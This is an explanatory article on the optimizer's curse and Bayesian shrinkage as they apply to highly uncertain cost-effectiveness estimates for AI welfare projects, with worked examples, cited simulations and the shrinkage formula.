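# The optimizer's curse and Bayesian shrinkage in estimates of AI welfare

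## What an expected-welfare figure for AI systems is made of

When people compare several options using uncertain estimates and pick the one with the highest estimate, that option tends to be worth less than estimated. This statistical bias is called the optimizer's curse. The standard correction, Bayesian shrinkage, moves an estimate towards what one would have expected before seeing it, and moves less reliable estimates further. Both are relevant to AI welfare, the study of whether AI systems can feel pleasure or suffering and what people should do if they can, because estimates in this field can be both very large and very uncertain.

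A charitable funder is comparing two proposals. One is for a health programme whose effects researchers have measured in trials. The other is for a project to improve the lives of AI systems, and its analyst calculates that each dollar does thousands of times more good than a dollar given to the health programme. Nobody has measured anything in the second case. Taking the figure at face value seems rash, but ignoring it would also be a mistake if there is a real chance that it is roughly right. To decide how much to trust it, the funder needs to know how the analyst arrived at it.

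### Five numbers multiplied together

The calculation is a multiplication. The analyst estimates how many AI systems the project could affect (N), how likely they are to be sentient, that is, able to feel (p), how much welfare each would have per year if it were sentient (w), how many years the effect lasts (t), and what share of that welfare the project would add or save (c):

welfare gained = N × p × w × t × c

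Dividing by the cost gives the welfare gained per dollar.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a $1 million project could affect a billion AI systems, each with a 10% chance of being sentient. If sentient, each would have as much welfare per year as a healthy person, and the project would raise that welfare by 1% for ten years. Multiplying these inputs gives ten million healthy years, or ten per dollar. If the health programme buys one healthy year for $100, the AI project is a thousand times better. But if three of the five inputs are each ten times too high, the two projects are equally good.

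The ten million healthy years are an expected value, the average of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. A lottery ticket with a one in ten chance of $100 has an expected value of $10, although it never pays $10. Similarly, the invented project delivers a hundred million healthy years if the systems are sentient and none if they are not. An expected-welfare figure is an estimate of this kind of average, for the welfare at stake or for the welfare an action would gain.

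Some of the five inputs are themselves products of several factors. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) describes ways a digital mind might get more well-being than a human from the same resources. It might think thousands of times faster, perhaps millions, so that one calendar year would contain thousands of years of experience. Its designers might let it spend far more of its time in pleasure than evolution lets humans do. More speculatively, its pleasures might be stronger than any a human brain can produce. It might also need less energy. If the energy that keeps one human alive for a month could run ten digital minds for a year, as the paper supposes at one point, that alone would be a factor of 120. An analyst who chooses a value for w has to take a position on all of these factors, usually without any data.

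The funder wants to know the project's true value, meaning what it would be worth if one knew everything relevant. She has only a value estimate, and the difference between the two is the estimate error. This error can come from any source, including a wrong theory of welfare or a slip in the arithmetic. An estimate is unbiased if its errors would average out to zero over many repetitions of the exercise. That is a fairly weak guarantee, since an unbiased estimate can still be very wrong on any one occasion.

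Before she opened the proposal, the funder also had some idea of what such projects achieve. A prior expresses that idea as a probability distribution, showing how common she expected useless, decent and spectacular projects to be.

### Counting digital minds

*Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (Shiller 2026), a report for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, gives a detailed estimate of N by projecting the number of digital minds up to 2050. It counts AI systems, whether or not they are sentient, that display enough of five observable traits: consistent goals, a stable personality, the ability to act in an environment, the ability to learn and change, and general intelligence. Shiller counts this way because it is easier to tell which systems look like candidates for moral concern than which ones really are. His totals can therefore be used for N, but they don't estimate p.

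He estimates the number in two ways. The first starts from demand for possible uses, including virtual friends, secretaries, robot pets and "simulants" that live inside simulated worlds. For each use, he assigns probability distributions to the date of the first viable product, the number of potential customers, the speed and ceiling of adoption, and the share of products that would count as minded. For robot pets, he gives a 50% chance that nobody ever develops a suitable product. A Monte Carlo simulation then repeatedly draws values from these distributions to produce a spread of outcomes for each year.

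The second way starts from supply. He projects the world's total computing power for AI, assumes that some share of it runs digital minds, and divides by the computing power that one mind needs. The unit is the FLOP, one elementary arithmetic operation on a chip. With 2 × 10^25 FLOP per second worldwide, 0.1% of it for digital minds and 10^18 per mind, there is room for 20,000 minds at once. (The report's own sentence has "two thousand" in words next to the correct figure in digits, which is a nice small specimen of estimate error.)

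| Year | Demand, median | Demand, mean | Demand, upper end | Supply, moderate scenario |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 4.8 million | 265 million | 2.3 billion | 44 million |
| 2035 | 253 million | 2.5 billion | 20 billion | 532 million |
| 2050 | 1.34 billion | 12 billion | 91 billion | 2.3 billion |

The supply column is based on the assumptions that 0.01% of computing power goes to digital minds and that each needs about as much as a small language model from 2023. Shiller's summary of both approaches is that there could be hundreds of millions of digital minds by the early 2030s and billions by 2050, with a 95% confidence interval that covers several orders of magnitude (factors of ten).

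Shiller's mean estimate for 2050, 12 billion, is nine times the median. A few scenarios that he considers unlikely, with enormous numbers of AI researchers, office workers and simulants, pull up the mean. An expected-welfare figure uses the mean because it is the expected value, so a figure based on 12 billion relies on those scenarios.

He also takes a step from a head count towards a welfare figure, multiplying the number of systems by their active hours per year and by a "mindedness" score based on the five traits. A virtual friend is active for six hours a week and a simulant around the clock, so with equal scores one simulant counts as much as 28 virtual friends. This changes the ranking of uses considerably. The calculation still doesn't include an estimate of how much any of these systems feels.

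### A comparison per dollar

Grilo (2025), in *Increasing the welfare of soil animals will remain much more cost-effective...*, estimates how much AI systems feel using welfare per FLOP and FLOP per dollar, without counting minds. He measures welfare in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), each equal to one year of human life in full health.

He assumes that a human brain performs 10^15 FLOP per second, or about 3.2 × 10^22 FLOP per year. If that year is worth one QALY, each FLOP is worth about 3.2 × 10^-23 QALY. He then assumes that a digital being has as much welfare per FLOP as a healthy human, though he guesses this is too generous. The best hardware on the research group Epoch AI's November 2023 list delivered 4.2 × 10^18 FLOP per dollar. Multiplying QALY per FLOP by FLOP per dollar gives 0.000133 QALY per dollar, or one healthy year of digital life for about $7,500.

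He compares this with a grant to the High Impact Philanthropy Fund, which lowers human mortality. Counting only humans, he finds the grant about 1,100 times as cost-effective as running digital minds. He then adds soil animals (ants, termites, springtails, mites and nematodes). People who survive eat more food, which requires more farmland, and farmland in his model holds fewer soil animals. He guesses that these animals' lives are worse than nothing, so he counts having fewer of them as a gain. Each dollar removes about five billion animal-years. He converts these into human terms by taking an animal's neuron count as a fraction of a human's and raising it to a power, preferably 0.5. The grant is then 530 million times as cost-effective as digital welfare. Hardware performance per dollar would have to double 29 times for digital welfare to catch up. That would take 61 years at the past pace,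 and he expects the pace to slow.

Here the AI option comes out worse and the nematodes get the very large figure, but the estimate is constructed the same way and has the same weakness. In the comments on the post, the researcher Lucius Caviola asked whether digital minds might turn out to be much more efficient at producing welfare than humans. Grilo replied that he did not know how to estimate digital welfare in any principled way. He later added that he is much more uncertain about how much welfare a conscious system would have per unit of time than about whether it is conscious. Caviola also asked about acting now to prevent large-scale suffering later, such as by setting norms for the treatment of digital minds. The calculation covers only the purchase of computing time, not this kind of action. Grilo answered that he is pessimistic about influencing a world 29 doublings away.

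The other side of the comparison is also uncertain. In December 2025, less than three months after publishing it, Grilo wrote that he had become very uncertain whether soil animals have good or bad lives, and whether farmland increases or decreases their number. A different answer to either question could turn the enormous benefit into an enormous harm. He correctly pointed out that this uncertainty need not change the expected value. Two distributions with the same mean give the same expected cost-effectiveness, even if one is ten times as wide as the other. An expected-welfare figure is therefore hard to interpret on its own, because 530 million could come from careful measurement or from a string of guesses.

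The most extreme figures come from letting N cover the whole future. Newberry (2021), in *How many lives does the future hold?*, estimates about 10^30 expected lives, and 10^28 on very pessimistic assumptions, mainly because of scenarios in which humanity spreads through space and most people exist in digital form. *Laying Some Cause-Prioritization Groundwork for Digital Minds*, a post on an effective altruism forum, mentions estimates of 10^54 to 10^58, with the warning that they are extremely sensitive to speculative assumptions. An analyst who starts from 10^54 can set each of the other four inputs at one in a billion and still get 10^18.

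### How the errors combine

Measuring errors in orders of magnitude makes sense for numbers like these. An estimate ten times too high has an error of +1, and one a hundred times too low has an error of −2. The standard deviation describes the typical size of these errors. If they follow a normal distribution (the bell curve), about two thirds are smaller than one standard deviation and about 95% are smaller than two. A standard deviation of one order of magnitude therefore means there is about a two in three chance that the truth lies within a factor of ten of the estimate.

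Based on Shiller's figures, a reasonable standard deviation for N is roughly one order of magnitude. His upper end for 2050, the 97.5th percentile, is 68 times his median, or 1.8 orders of magnitude above it. On a bell curve, that percentile lies about two standard deviations above the middle, so one standard deviation is about 0.9 orders of magnitude. This is probably a bit too wide as a description of his model, because he adds up the upper ends of all the separate uses as if they would all come true together. It is probably too narrow as a measure of how far the model could be from the truth, since he says his inputs carry his own biases.

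We use 1 for N, and guess 1.4 for welfare per system and 1 for the change the project brings about. We treat the duration as known and leave out the probability of sentience, which needs separate handling because a system that feels nothing has a true value of zero, and repeatedly dividing by ten never reaches zero.

When numbers are multiplied, their orders of magnitude add up, and so do their errors. If the errors are independent, some will be too high while others are too low, and they partly cancel. For this reason one doesn't add the standard deviations themselves. One adds their squares and takes the square root:

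√(1² + 1.4² + 1²) = √3.96 ≈ 2

The supply-side estimates in Shiller's report show how much the range of a result depends on how the ranges of its inputs are combined. For 2050, his scenarios for total computing power span 4.5 orders of magnitude, and the share used for digital minds spans 4. The computing power one mind needs spans 2.9, from a small language model to a human brain. The input values that give the fewest minds yield about a thousand, and those that give the most yield about 2 × 10^14. This range is a little over 11 orders of magnitude, the sum of the three input spans. If the inputs vary independently, a range that is as likely to contain the true number of minds as each input's range is to contain that input's true value spans only about 6.6 orders of magnitude.

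The total of 2 assumes that the three errors are independent, but they could be positively or negatively correlated. An analyst who is too optimistic about AI progress may overestimate both the number of systems and the richness of their experience. The total would be 2.8 if the correlations were 0.5, and 3.4 if all three errors were perfectly correlated. Grilo, however, suspects that the more digital minds there are, the less welfare each will have. Errors in the number of minds and in the welfare of each would then tend to offset each other, and the total would be smaller.

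With a standard deviation of two orders of magnitude, the true value has a two in three chance of lying within a factor of a hundred of the estimate, and about one time in twenty it is off by more than a factor of ten thousand. The invented project's thousandfold advantage is three orders of magnitude, or one and a half standard deviations. Estimates are too high by at least that much about 7% of the time. A funder who reads fifteen proposals for projects no better than the health programme should therefore expect about one to show at least a thousandfold advantage.

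## Why the option with the highest estimate is usually overestimated

A funder comparing fifteen proposals will want to fund the one with an estimated thousandfold advantage, and that estimate is more likely than any of the others to be far too high. This is true even if the analyst behind it worked as carefully as the other fourteen, because the bias arises when the funder chooses a proposal for its high estimate.

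Smith and Winkler (2006) gave this bias its name in *The Optimizer's Curse*. They wrote for decision analysts, who estimate the value of each option open to a client and recommend the one with the highest estimate. Such a study might cost $50,000, while finding the true values would cost millions, so every estimate contains some error. Smith and Winkler showed that even if every estimate is unbiased, a client who always follows the recommendation will on average get less value than estimated, by an amount called the expected disappointment.

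### The proof

The engineer Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a proof that takes only two steps. Call the option with the highest estimate the pick, and the option with the highest true value the best option. They may or may not be the same one. Then:

(pick's estimate − pick's true value)
≥ (pick's estimate − best option's true value)
≥ (best option's estimate − best option's true value)

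The first step holds because the best option's true value is at least as high as the pick's, so subtracting it gives an equal or smaller result. The second holds because no option has a higher estimate than the pick. The last line is the estimate error of the best option. Which option is truly best does not depend on the estimates, so over many repetitions this error averages zero. The pick's error is never smaller, so its average is at least zero, and it is above zero whenever errors can change which option has the highest estimate.

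The proof requires only that the errors are unbiased. They don't have to be independent or follow a bell curve. The proof doesn't show how large the disappointment will be.

### How large the disappointment is

In Smith and Winkler's simplest example, three options are all worth exactly zero. Their estimates are independent and normally distributed around zero, with a standard deviation of one. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so choosing the option with the highest estimate means overestimating its value by 0.85 standard deviations on average, even though each option's estimate is unbiased.

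The disappointment grows with the number of options, but at a slowing rate. It is 0.56 standard deviations with two options, 1.03 with four, 1.54 with ten and about 2 with thirty. The last figure is easy to check. A single estimate has a 97.7% chance of being less than two standard deviations too high, so the chance that this is true of all thirty is 0.977^30, or about 50%. So about half the time at least one estimate is too high by two standard deviations or more, and the funder picks the highest estimate.

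Going from thirty options to a thousand adds only about 1.2 standard deviations to the expected overestimate, while doubling the size of the errors doubles it. The size of the errors is therefore the bigger worry for AI welfare. The standard deviation worked out earlier for an AI welfare figure was two orders of magnitude. If the errors average zero on that logarithmic scale, the highest of thirty equally good options looks about ten thousand times better than it is. If the typical error were only a factor of two, as it might be for a health programme with good trials, it would look about four times better.

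When all the options are equally good, the funder's choice makes no difference to the outcome, but she expects too much from it. Usually some options are better than others, and the estimates help her find them. Smith and Winkler simulated a choice among three options whose true values are equally spaced. The disappointment shrinks as the spacing grows, but more slowly than they first reported. Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected the original figures, which came from a faulty simulation.

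| Gap between options, in standard deviations of the error | Disappointment as printed in 2006 | Corrected disappointment | Chance of picking the best option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 0.4 | 0.51 | 0.78 | 50% |
| 1 | 0.22 | 0.54 | 73% |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.21 | 92% |
| 3 | 0.00 | 0.07 | 98% |

At a gap of one standard deviation the funder finds the best option 73% of the time and is still disappointed by 0.54 standard deviations on average, more than twice the printed figure. Some of this comes from occasions when she chooses correctly, because the best option is more likely to come out on top when its own estimate is too high. (Ben-Haim's notes, written twelve years after the correction, still reprint the old numbers.)

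The same real differences between projects can be easy to detect in one field and hard to detect in another, depending on how large the errors in the estimates are. Suppose there are three projects, the second ten times as good as the first and the third ten times as good as the second. If these are health programmes whose estimates are typically off by a factor of two, each gap is about three standard deviations of the error. The funder almost always picks the best project, and its estimate is about 5% too high. If they are AI welfare projects whose estimates are typically off by a factor of 100, each gap is only half a standard deviation. The funder then picks the best project a little more than half the time, and the winning estimate is typically about thirty times too high.

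### Speculative options against well-measured ones

Gelman (2026), in *The optimizer's curse*, stresses that the curse is an over-optimistic estimate and need not involve a bad choice. His example is a decision tree with a choice between two options at the end of each branch. Choosing the option with the higher estimate each time is sensible, but averaging those higher estimates overstates the value of the whole tree. A funder who plans to commission several AI welfare studies and then back whichever project looks best would overvalue her plan in the same way.

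If all the estimates are about equally noisy, choosing the highest is still the best policy. In a February 2026 blog post, *The best cause will disappoint you*, titotal simulated choosing among thirty charities. Their true values, in lives saved per million dollars, varied around zero with a standard deviation of 100, and the estimation errors had a standard deviation of 50. Over ten thousand runs, the highest estimate was typically about 50 lives too high, or roughly 25%, but the charity with that estimate was actually the best in slightly more than half of the runs.

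The result is very different when some estimates are much noisier than others. In a second simulation, titotal kept the error at 50 for fifteen well-measured charities and set it to 200 for fifteen speculative ones. The true values of both groups came from the same distribution, so the speculative charities were no better on average. One of them had the highest estimate 93% of the time, and choosing it over the top well-measured charity was wrong in about 70% of cases. A funder who ignored the speculative charities saved nearly twice as many lives as one who chose the highest estimate.

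Larger errors spread the estimates out further, so the highest one tends to be a bigger overestimate. On titotal's assumptions, the best-looking speculative charity has an average estimate of about 390 lives saved but actually saves about 80, while the best-looking well-measured charity has an average estimate of about 195 and saves about 155. The speculative estimates are so noisy that ranking them does little to identify the good charities.

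This depends on the true values varying equally in both groups, as titotal acknowledges. If the true values of the speculative charities had a standard deviation of 400 instead of 100, the best-looking one would have an estimate of about 780 and actually save about 620, and the funder should choose it. Someone who favours AI welfare work could argue that this case is more realistic, because a project might affect a thousand AI systems or a billion, while no health programme can help more people than exist. But the wide range of published estimates doesn't establish this, because large errors would also produce a wide range. Distinguishing real variation from error requires some idea of how much the true values vary, which a prior provides.

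Cautious inputs are only a limited remedy. Even a pessimistic figure, such as Newberry's 10^28 future lives, is not necessarily safe. In March 2026, a follow-up test with titotal's model found that cancelling the curse among thirty speculative charities required subtracting about 350 lives from each charity's estimate, although the best charity really saves only about 200. An analyst this pessimistic would underestimate about 95% of all charities but estimate the top one about right. Subtracting the same amount from every estimate also leaves the ranking unchanged, so noisy options keep their advantage.

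Better measurement improves the ranking. With thirty charities in the same model, reducing the error from 200 to 50 raises the number of lives the chosen charity actually saves from 85 to 181 per million dollars. Someone with $100 million to give could therefore spend up to $53 million on better estimates and still save more lives than by donating it all using the original ones. This supports funding AI welfare research before projects, but only to a limited extent, because nobody knows how much money it would take to reduce the error in estimates of whether an AI system feels anything, or whether money could reduce it at all.

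### When a high estimate is a bad sign

In these simulations, the funder knows which charities are speculative. In practice, she often has to guess how reliable an analysis is. A very high estimate is a clue that the analysis is unreliable, because careless analyses produce such estimates quite often and careful ones rarely do.

Denrell and Liu (2012), in *Top performers are not the most impressive when extreme performance indicates unreliability*, studied this problem for people and firms. In their model, performance depends on merit and on how strongly early luck feeds on itself, for example when listeners choose songs that are already popular. Extreme success occurs mostly where this feedback is strongest and luck matters more than merit, so the very top performers can have less merit on average than those just below them. Liu and Tsay (2023), in *A normative theory of luck*, illustrate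 this with 8,297 acts in the American music charts between 1980 and 2008. After an act reached the top 20, its next single could be expected to peak at only about 40th to 45th place. Acts that peaked between 22nd and 30th had the best prospects for their next single.

The same thing can happen with estimates. Suppose the funder receives a charity estimate from titotal's model and, before seeing the number, thinks the analysis is equally likely to be well-measured (error 50) or speculative (error 200). By Bayes' rule, if the estimate is 200 lives, there is a 38% chance that the analysis is well-measured, and the charity's true value averages about 85. If the estimate is 400 lives, that chance falls below 2%, and the true value averages about 84. Doubling the estimate doesn't raise the average true value, because the analysis behind the larger estimate is almost certainly speculative.

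With a bigger difference in reliability, a higher estimate can imply a lower average true value. If speculative analyses had an error of 1,000 lives, an estimate of 200 would correspond to an average true value of about 105, and an estimate of 400 to only about 9.

This effect requires uncertainty about reliability. Denrell and Liu note in their later *When Reinforcing Processes Generate an Outcome-Quality Dip* that it disappears if the observer knows how strong the feedback is. A funder comparing AI welfare figures knows that all of them are speculative, so an enormous figure gives her less new information than it would among medical trials. But some figures are more speculative than others, and a one-page summary may not show whether someone multiplied five rough guesses or checked each input. In that case, a result of 10^18 is some evidence that the inputs were rough guesses.

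### Errors that all AI welfare options share

The simulations above also assume that the estimates' errors are independent. AI welfare estimates often share errors because they use the same probability of sentience and similar guesses about welfare per system. Smith and Winkler give an example with two equally good options, where each estimate is equally likely to be too high or too low by a fixed amount. If the errors are independent, at least one estimate is too high 75% of the time, so the chosen option is overestimated on average. If both estimates always err in the same direction, the chosen option's estimate is too high only half the time, and the expected disappointment is zero.

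The March 2026 tests of titotal's model gave the same result with thirty charities. As the shared part of the error grew, the optimizer's curse weakened and the chosen charity actually saved more lives. When all of the error was shared, the ranking was correct, although every estimate could still be badly wrong.

If a funder has already decided to spend her money on AI welfare, an error that raises every estimate by the same factor will not stop her from choosing the right project. For example, if her analyst uses a 10% probability of sentience where 0.1% would be right, all the AI figures are a hundred times too high, but their order stays the same. The error matters much more to a funder who is also considering health programmes, because it can place an AI project above all of them when it should rank well below them. Comparing the AI projects with one another will not reveal the mistake.

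Suppose, using the earlier error figures for an AI welfare estimate, that thirty AI projects share the errors in the number of systems and in welfare per system, which together have a standard deviation of about 1.7 orders of magnitude. Only the error in the change each project brings about, with a standard deviation of 1, is separate. The highest of the thirty separate errors will be about +2 orders of magnitude. If all thirty projects are exactly as good as a well-measured health programme, the AI project with the highest estimate will therefore look better than the programme unless the shared error is below −2. It will look better about 87% of the time, and its estimate will be a hundred times higher on average. If all the errors were independent, it would look better almost every time, by a factor of about ten thousand. Sharing errors reduces the bias considerably, but a hundredfold overestimate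 is still large enough to determine what gets funded.

A shared error can also make estimates too low. If analysts are too quick to dismiss AI sentience, all AI welfare projects look worse than they are, and a funder who compares causes will pass over them. She will then probably never commission the studies that could correct the mistake, whereas an overestimate that attracts money has some chance of attracting scrutiny too.

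Estimates of real AI welfare options share only some of their errors. A simulated person and a virtual friend may differ in how likely they are to be sentient, and an analyst can be wrong about one and right about the other. Research into whether AI systems are sentient may be valuable even if they aren't. The more the options differ in these ways, the closer the errors are to being independent.

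### Selection before the funder sees a figure

The optimizer's curse can affect a funder who receives only one AI welfare estimate, because other people may have already selected it from many. For example, an analyst might have a dozen ideas, model only the one that looks most promising, try several sets of assumptions, and write up the most interesting result. Readers then share the posts with surprising numbers and forget those with unremarkable results. This selection can happen without anyone being dishonest or seeing all the candidates.

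The hypothetical project described at the beginning had an estimated thousandfold advantage over the health programme. If its estimate has a standard error of two orders of magnitude and is the highest of ten that could have reached the funder, the expected disappointment is 1.54 × 2, or about three orders of magnitude. So even if all ten projects were no better than the health programme, we would expect the highest estimate to show about a thousandfold advantage. But the funder doesn't know whether there were two candidates, ten or a hundred. Some selection also works in the opposite direction, because analysts throw out results that look absurdly high and may be too embarrassed to publish others.

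Analysts then reuse published numbers. An analyst who needs a figure for the number of digital minds can now take it from Shiller instead of estimating it herself, and can choose among his median, his mean and his upper end. This saves effort, and his estimate is probably more careful than hers would have been. But any error in it will reappear in every model that uses it, and several models may seem to confirm one another when they only share an input.

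Repeated selection can make this overestimation worse when errors persist. *When More Selection is Worse* (Denrell, Liu and Le Mens, 2017) simulated fifty firms, about half of them highly skilled, whose performance was the sum of skill and luck. In every round, new firms replaced the worst-performing 10%. Each firm kept the luck it started with. If luck followed a normal distribution, the share of skilled firms kept rising. If extreme luck was much more common than in a normal distribution, the share rose at first and then fell back towards 50%, because in the long run only firms with extraordinary luck survived, and skill had little effect on which firms those were. When the firms drew new luck in every round, selection worked well under both distributions.

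Repeating a published figure does not change its error, so a number that has circulated for years has not passed many tests unless people have recalculated it from different evidence. If they have, much of the overestimate may already be gone. titotal argues that in charity evaluation, extra scrutiny of the top candidates tends to lower their estimates, so a full correction for the optimizer's curse afterwards would correct part of the overestimate twice.

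Dropping the calculations doesn't avoid the optimizer's curse either, because a funder who goes by her overall impression of each project still has errors in her impressions and still picks the project that impresses her most. titotal suspects this makes matters worse, since gut feelings add a new source of error.

### Related effects

The best-known relative of the optimizer's curse is the winner's curse in auctions. Many bidders estimate the value of the same item, such as an oil field, and the one with the highest estimate wins and tends to pay too much. Armstrong (2016) observes in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* that everyone else in the auction, and potentially everyone in the world with an interest in the item, thought it was worth less than the winner did. The mathematics of the two curses is nearly the same, but the optimizer's curse arises even if one person estimates many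 different things. A bidder can protect herself by working out what the item is probably worth if her estimate is the highest, and lowering her bid accordingly.

Regression to the mean is the tendency of extreme measurements to be followed by less extreme ones. If the funder re-evaluated all her proposals, the highest estimates would tend to fall and the lowest would tend to rise, whether or not she intended to fund any of them. The optimizer's curse concerns only the option she picks, and it is a problem because she relies on that option's estimate.

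The unilateralist's curse affects groups in which anyone can act alone. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) considers several people with the same goals who each estimate the value of an initiative and go ahead if their estimate is positive. The initiative therefore happens whenever the most optimistic estimate is positive. If its true value is −1 and the errors have a standard deviation of 1, a single person wrongly goes ahead 16% of the time. With five people, the chance that at least one does so is 58%. One of the paper's examples is Thomas Austin, a landowner who released a dozen or two rabbits in Australia in 1859, which many others could have done before him but hadn't.

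*Digital minds advocacy and the unilateralist's curse* applies this to AI welfare. In its example, ten organisations must each judge whether to turn AI welfare into a national political issue now, when waiting would be better. Each has a 90% chance of judging correctly, so the chance that all ten do is only about 35%. If checking their reasoning internally and with one another cut each organisation's error rate to 3%, that chance would rise to about 74%. The post also recommends asking others first, voting, and setting a higher bar for acting alone.

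Bostrom and colleagues propose a general principle of conformity, which would make people less willing to act alone in such situations. The essay *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects that the historical record does not support this principle, as Bostrom and colleagues concede. The objection is about how much people should defer to one another. It does not affect the statistical result, which requires only independent errors and a decision that any one person can make.

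An AI welfare funder can run into both curses at once. She may estimate the value of fifteen proposals and pick the one with the highest estimate, which may still be available because nine other funders looked at it and declined. Her estimate is then the highest of her own fifteen and also the highest of the ten that different funders made of that project. If the others declined only because they don't fund AI projects, their refusals aren't evidence about its value, so it is worth asking them why they declined.

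## How Bayesian shrinkage corrects the estimates

A funder can correct for the optimizer's curse by combining each estimate with a prior using Bayes' rule, as Smith and Winkler propose in *The optimizer's curse*. The funder then chooses the option with the highest posterior mean, which is the expected true value given both the prior and the estimate. This method lowers high estimates, and it lowers noisy ones the most. Subtracting the same amount from every estimate would leave the noisy options on top.

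### The formula

The simplest case assumes that true values follow a normal distribution and that estimate errors do too. Let m be the mean of the prior and τ its standard deviation. Let V be the estimate and σ the standard deviation of its error. By Bayes' rule, the probability of any candidate true value x is proportional to its prior probability multiplied by the probability of getting the estimate V if x were true. With two normal distributions, this product is proportional to

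exp(−(x − m)² / 2τ²) × exp(−(V − x)² / 2σ²)

The first factor shrinks as x moves away from the prior mean, and the second shrinks as x moves away from the estimate. Their product is another bell curve, so its mean lies at its peak. At the peak, a small change in x gains as much on one factor as it loses on the other:

(x − m) / τ² = (V − x) / σ²

Solving for x gives

corrected value = α × V + (1 − α) × m, where α = 1 / (1 + σ²/τ²)

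A shrinkage weight α of 1 leaves the estimate unchanged, and a weight of 0 replaces it with the prior mean. When the errors are as large as the real differences between options, α is 0.5.

*A Note Concerning a Selection “Paradox” of Dawid’s* (Senn, 2008) uses an equivalent version based on precision, which is one divided by the variance. The corrected value is the average of the estimate and the prior mean, weighted by their precisions, and its precision is the sum of their precisions. This version makes it easy to add further evidence.

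In titotal's simulation of charities, m is 0 and τ is 100 lives saved per million dollars. For the well-measured charities σ is 50, so σ²/τ² is 0.25 and α is 0.8. For the speculative ones σ is 200, so σ²/τ² is 4 and α is 0.2. An estimate of 250 lives therefore becomes 200 for a well-measured charity and 50 for a speculative one. To reach a corrected value of 200, a speculative charity needs an estimate of 1,000, four times the 250 that a well-measured charity needs.

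The fourfold rule holds only because the prior mean is zero. If the average charity saved 50 lives, a well-measured estimate of 200 would become 170. A speculative charity could match that with an estimate of 650 instead of 800, because the prior mean has more influence when an estimate gets less weight.

Because the ratio of σ to τ is squared, the weight falls quickly once errors exceed the real differences. titotal's rule of thumb is that ten times the uncertainty means about a hundredth of the weight. But a large error alone doesn't justify a large discount. If the true values of the speculative charities had a standard deviation of 400, their α would also be 0.8, and the funder should treat their estimates like those of the well-measured charities.

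### What the correction did in the simulation

After titotal multiplied the speculative estimates by 0.2 and the well-measured ones by 0.8, a well-measured charity ranked first in about 90% of the runs, up from 7% before the correction. Between the top charities of the two groups, the corrected estimates ranked the one that was actually better higher in about 75% of the runs.

Choosing by corrected estimate also saved more lives on average than always choosing the top speculative charity or always choosing the top well-measured one. On titotal's assumptions, though, its advantage over ignoring the speculative charities is only less than two lives per million dollars, when the chosen charity saves about 155. Nearly all of the benefit comes from no longer being misled by noise, and the rest comes from the occasional speculative charity whose estimate is high enough to win even after an 80%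 discount.

If all the options have the same prior and the same error, they also have the same α, so the correction cannot change their order. In titotal's first simulation, with thirty equally noisy charities, the correction made overestimates and underestimates of the top charity equally common, but the funder still picked the same charity. Someone choosing among equally speculative AI welfare projects would likewise fund the same project after the correction but expect less from it.

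The order can change when the options differ in reliability or in their prior means. For example, a speculative estimate of 400 lives shrinks to 80, while a well-measured estimate of 150 shrinks to 120 and now ranks higher. When readers of *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, an introduction to the subject, asked in the comments whether the correction would ever change a decision, one of them replied with an example about ten boxes of gold coins. One box is accurately labelled 50. The other nine contain 45 coins each, but each label is off by the difference between two rolls of a twenty-sided die, and the highest is 60. The best choice is therefore the box labelled 50.

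### Why the corrected estimates do not disappoint

If the prior and the assumed errors are right, choosing the option with the highest posterior mean does not lead to disappointment on average. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) gives a short proof. The funder makes the same choice whenever she sees a particular set of estimates. Over all those occasions, the average true value of that choice is by definition its posterior mean, so her average surprise is zero. This is true for every set of estimates, so it is also zero overall.

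The proof also shows that she makes better choices. Any other rule based on the same estimates will sometimes pick an option with a lower posterior mean, which yields less value on average.

This may seem odd, since the original estimates were unbiased. Van Zwet and Cator (2020) explain it in *The Significance Filter, the Winner's Curse and the Need to Shrink* by distinguishing two kinds of average. Among speculative charities that truly save 100 lives, the original estimates average 100 and the corrected ones only 20, so the correction looks badly biased. But speculative charities with an original estimate of 100 save 20 lives on average, so for them the corrected estimate is right on average and the original is 80 too high. A funder can see the estimate but not the true value, so she needs the second average.

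The guarantee depends on the prior being right. Suppose she wrongly believes that the true values have a standard deviation of 200 instead of 100. Her α for speculative charities is then 0.5, and she corrects the typical top estimate of 390 lives to 195, although the charity saves about 80. If she assumes a standard deviation of 50, she corrects the estimate to 23 and may turn down a good option. The 2019 post suggests that people's priors are usually too wide, because a wide prior expresses ignorance, so some disappointment would remain after the correction.

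### A single estimate also needs shrinking

The formula for α doesn't depend on how many options there are or how the funder found them. A funder who receives one speculative estimate of 400 lives, and has no reason to think anyone selected it, should still correct it to 80. Charities that truly save 400 lives are extremely rare, because they are four standard deviations above average. Ordinary charities whose estimates are much too high are far more common, so they account for most estimates of 400.

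A shrunken estimate needs no extra discount for being the highest of many. The statistician A. P. Dawid pointed this out in 1994, and Senn tested it with a simulation of a thousand runs. In each run, he drew ten true values with a variance of 1 and added errors with a variance of 4, so the shrinkage factor α was 0.2. He kept one of the ten at random in half of the runs and the one with the highest estimate in the other half. For each unit of the estimate, the true value rose by an average of 0.19 in the random group and 0.20 in the selected group, a difference due to chance. The selected estimates were higher, so shrinkage lowers them more in absolute terms, but by the same proportion.

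This result holds only if the estimates belong to different options. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd, Friedberg and colleagues, 2025) contrasts two situations at a company that tests product changes. The ordinary correction is enough if the company tests many different changes once each and launches the successful ones. But if it tests one change many times and uses only the tests that went well, it must also correct for that selection.

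In AI welfare, an analyst may estimate ten projects once each and publish the highest estimate, or estimate one project under ten sets of assumptions and publish the highest result. Suppose the published figure is 400 lives, with titotal's speculative error of 200. The corrected value is 80 in the first case but only about 44 in the second, if the ten results had independent errors. It is lower in the second case because the highest of ten estimates of the same thing is usually far too high. A funder should therefore ask how many versions of the model the analyst ran.

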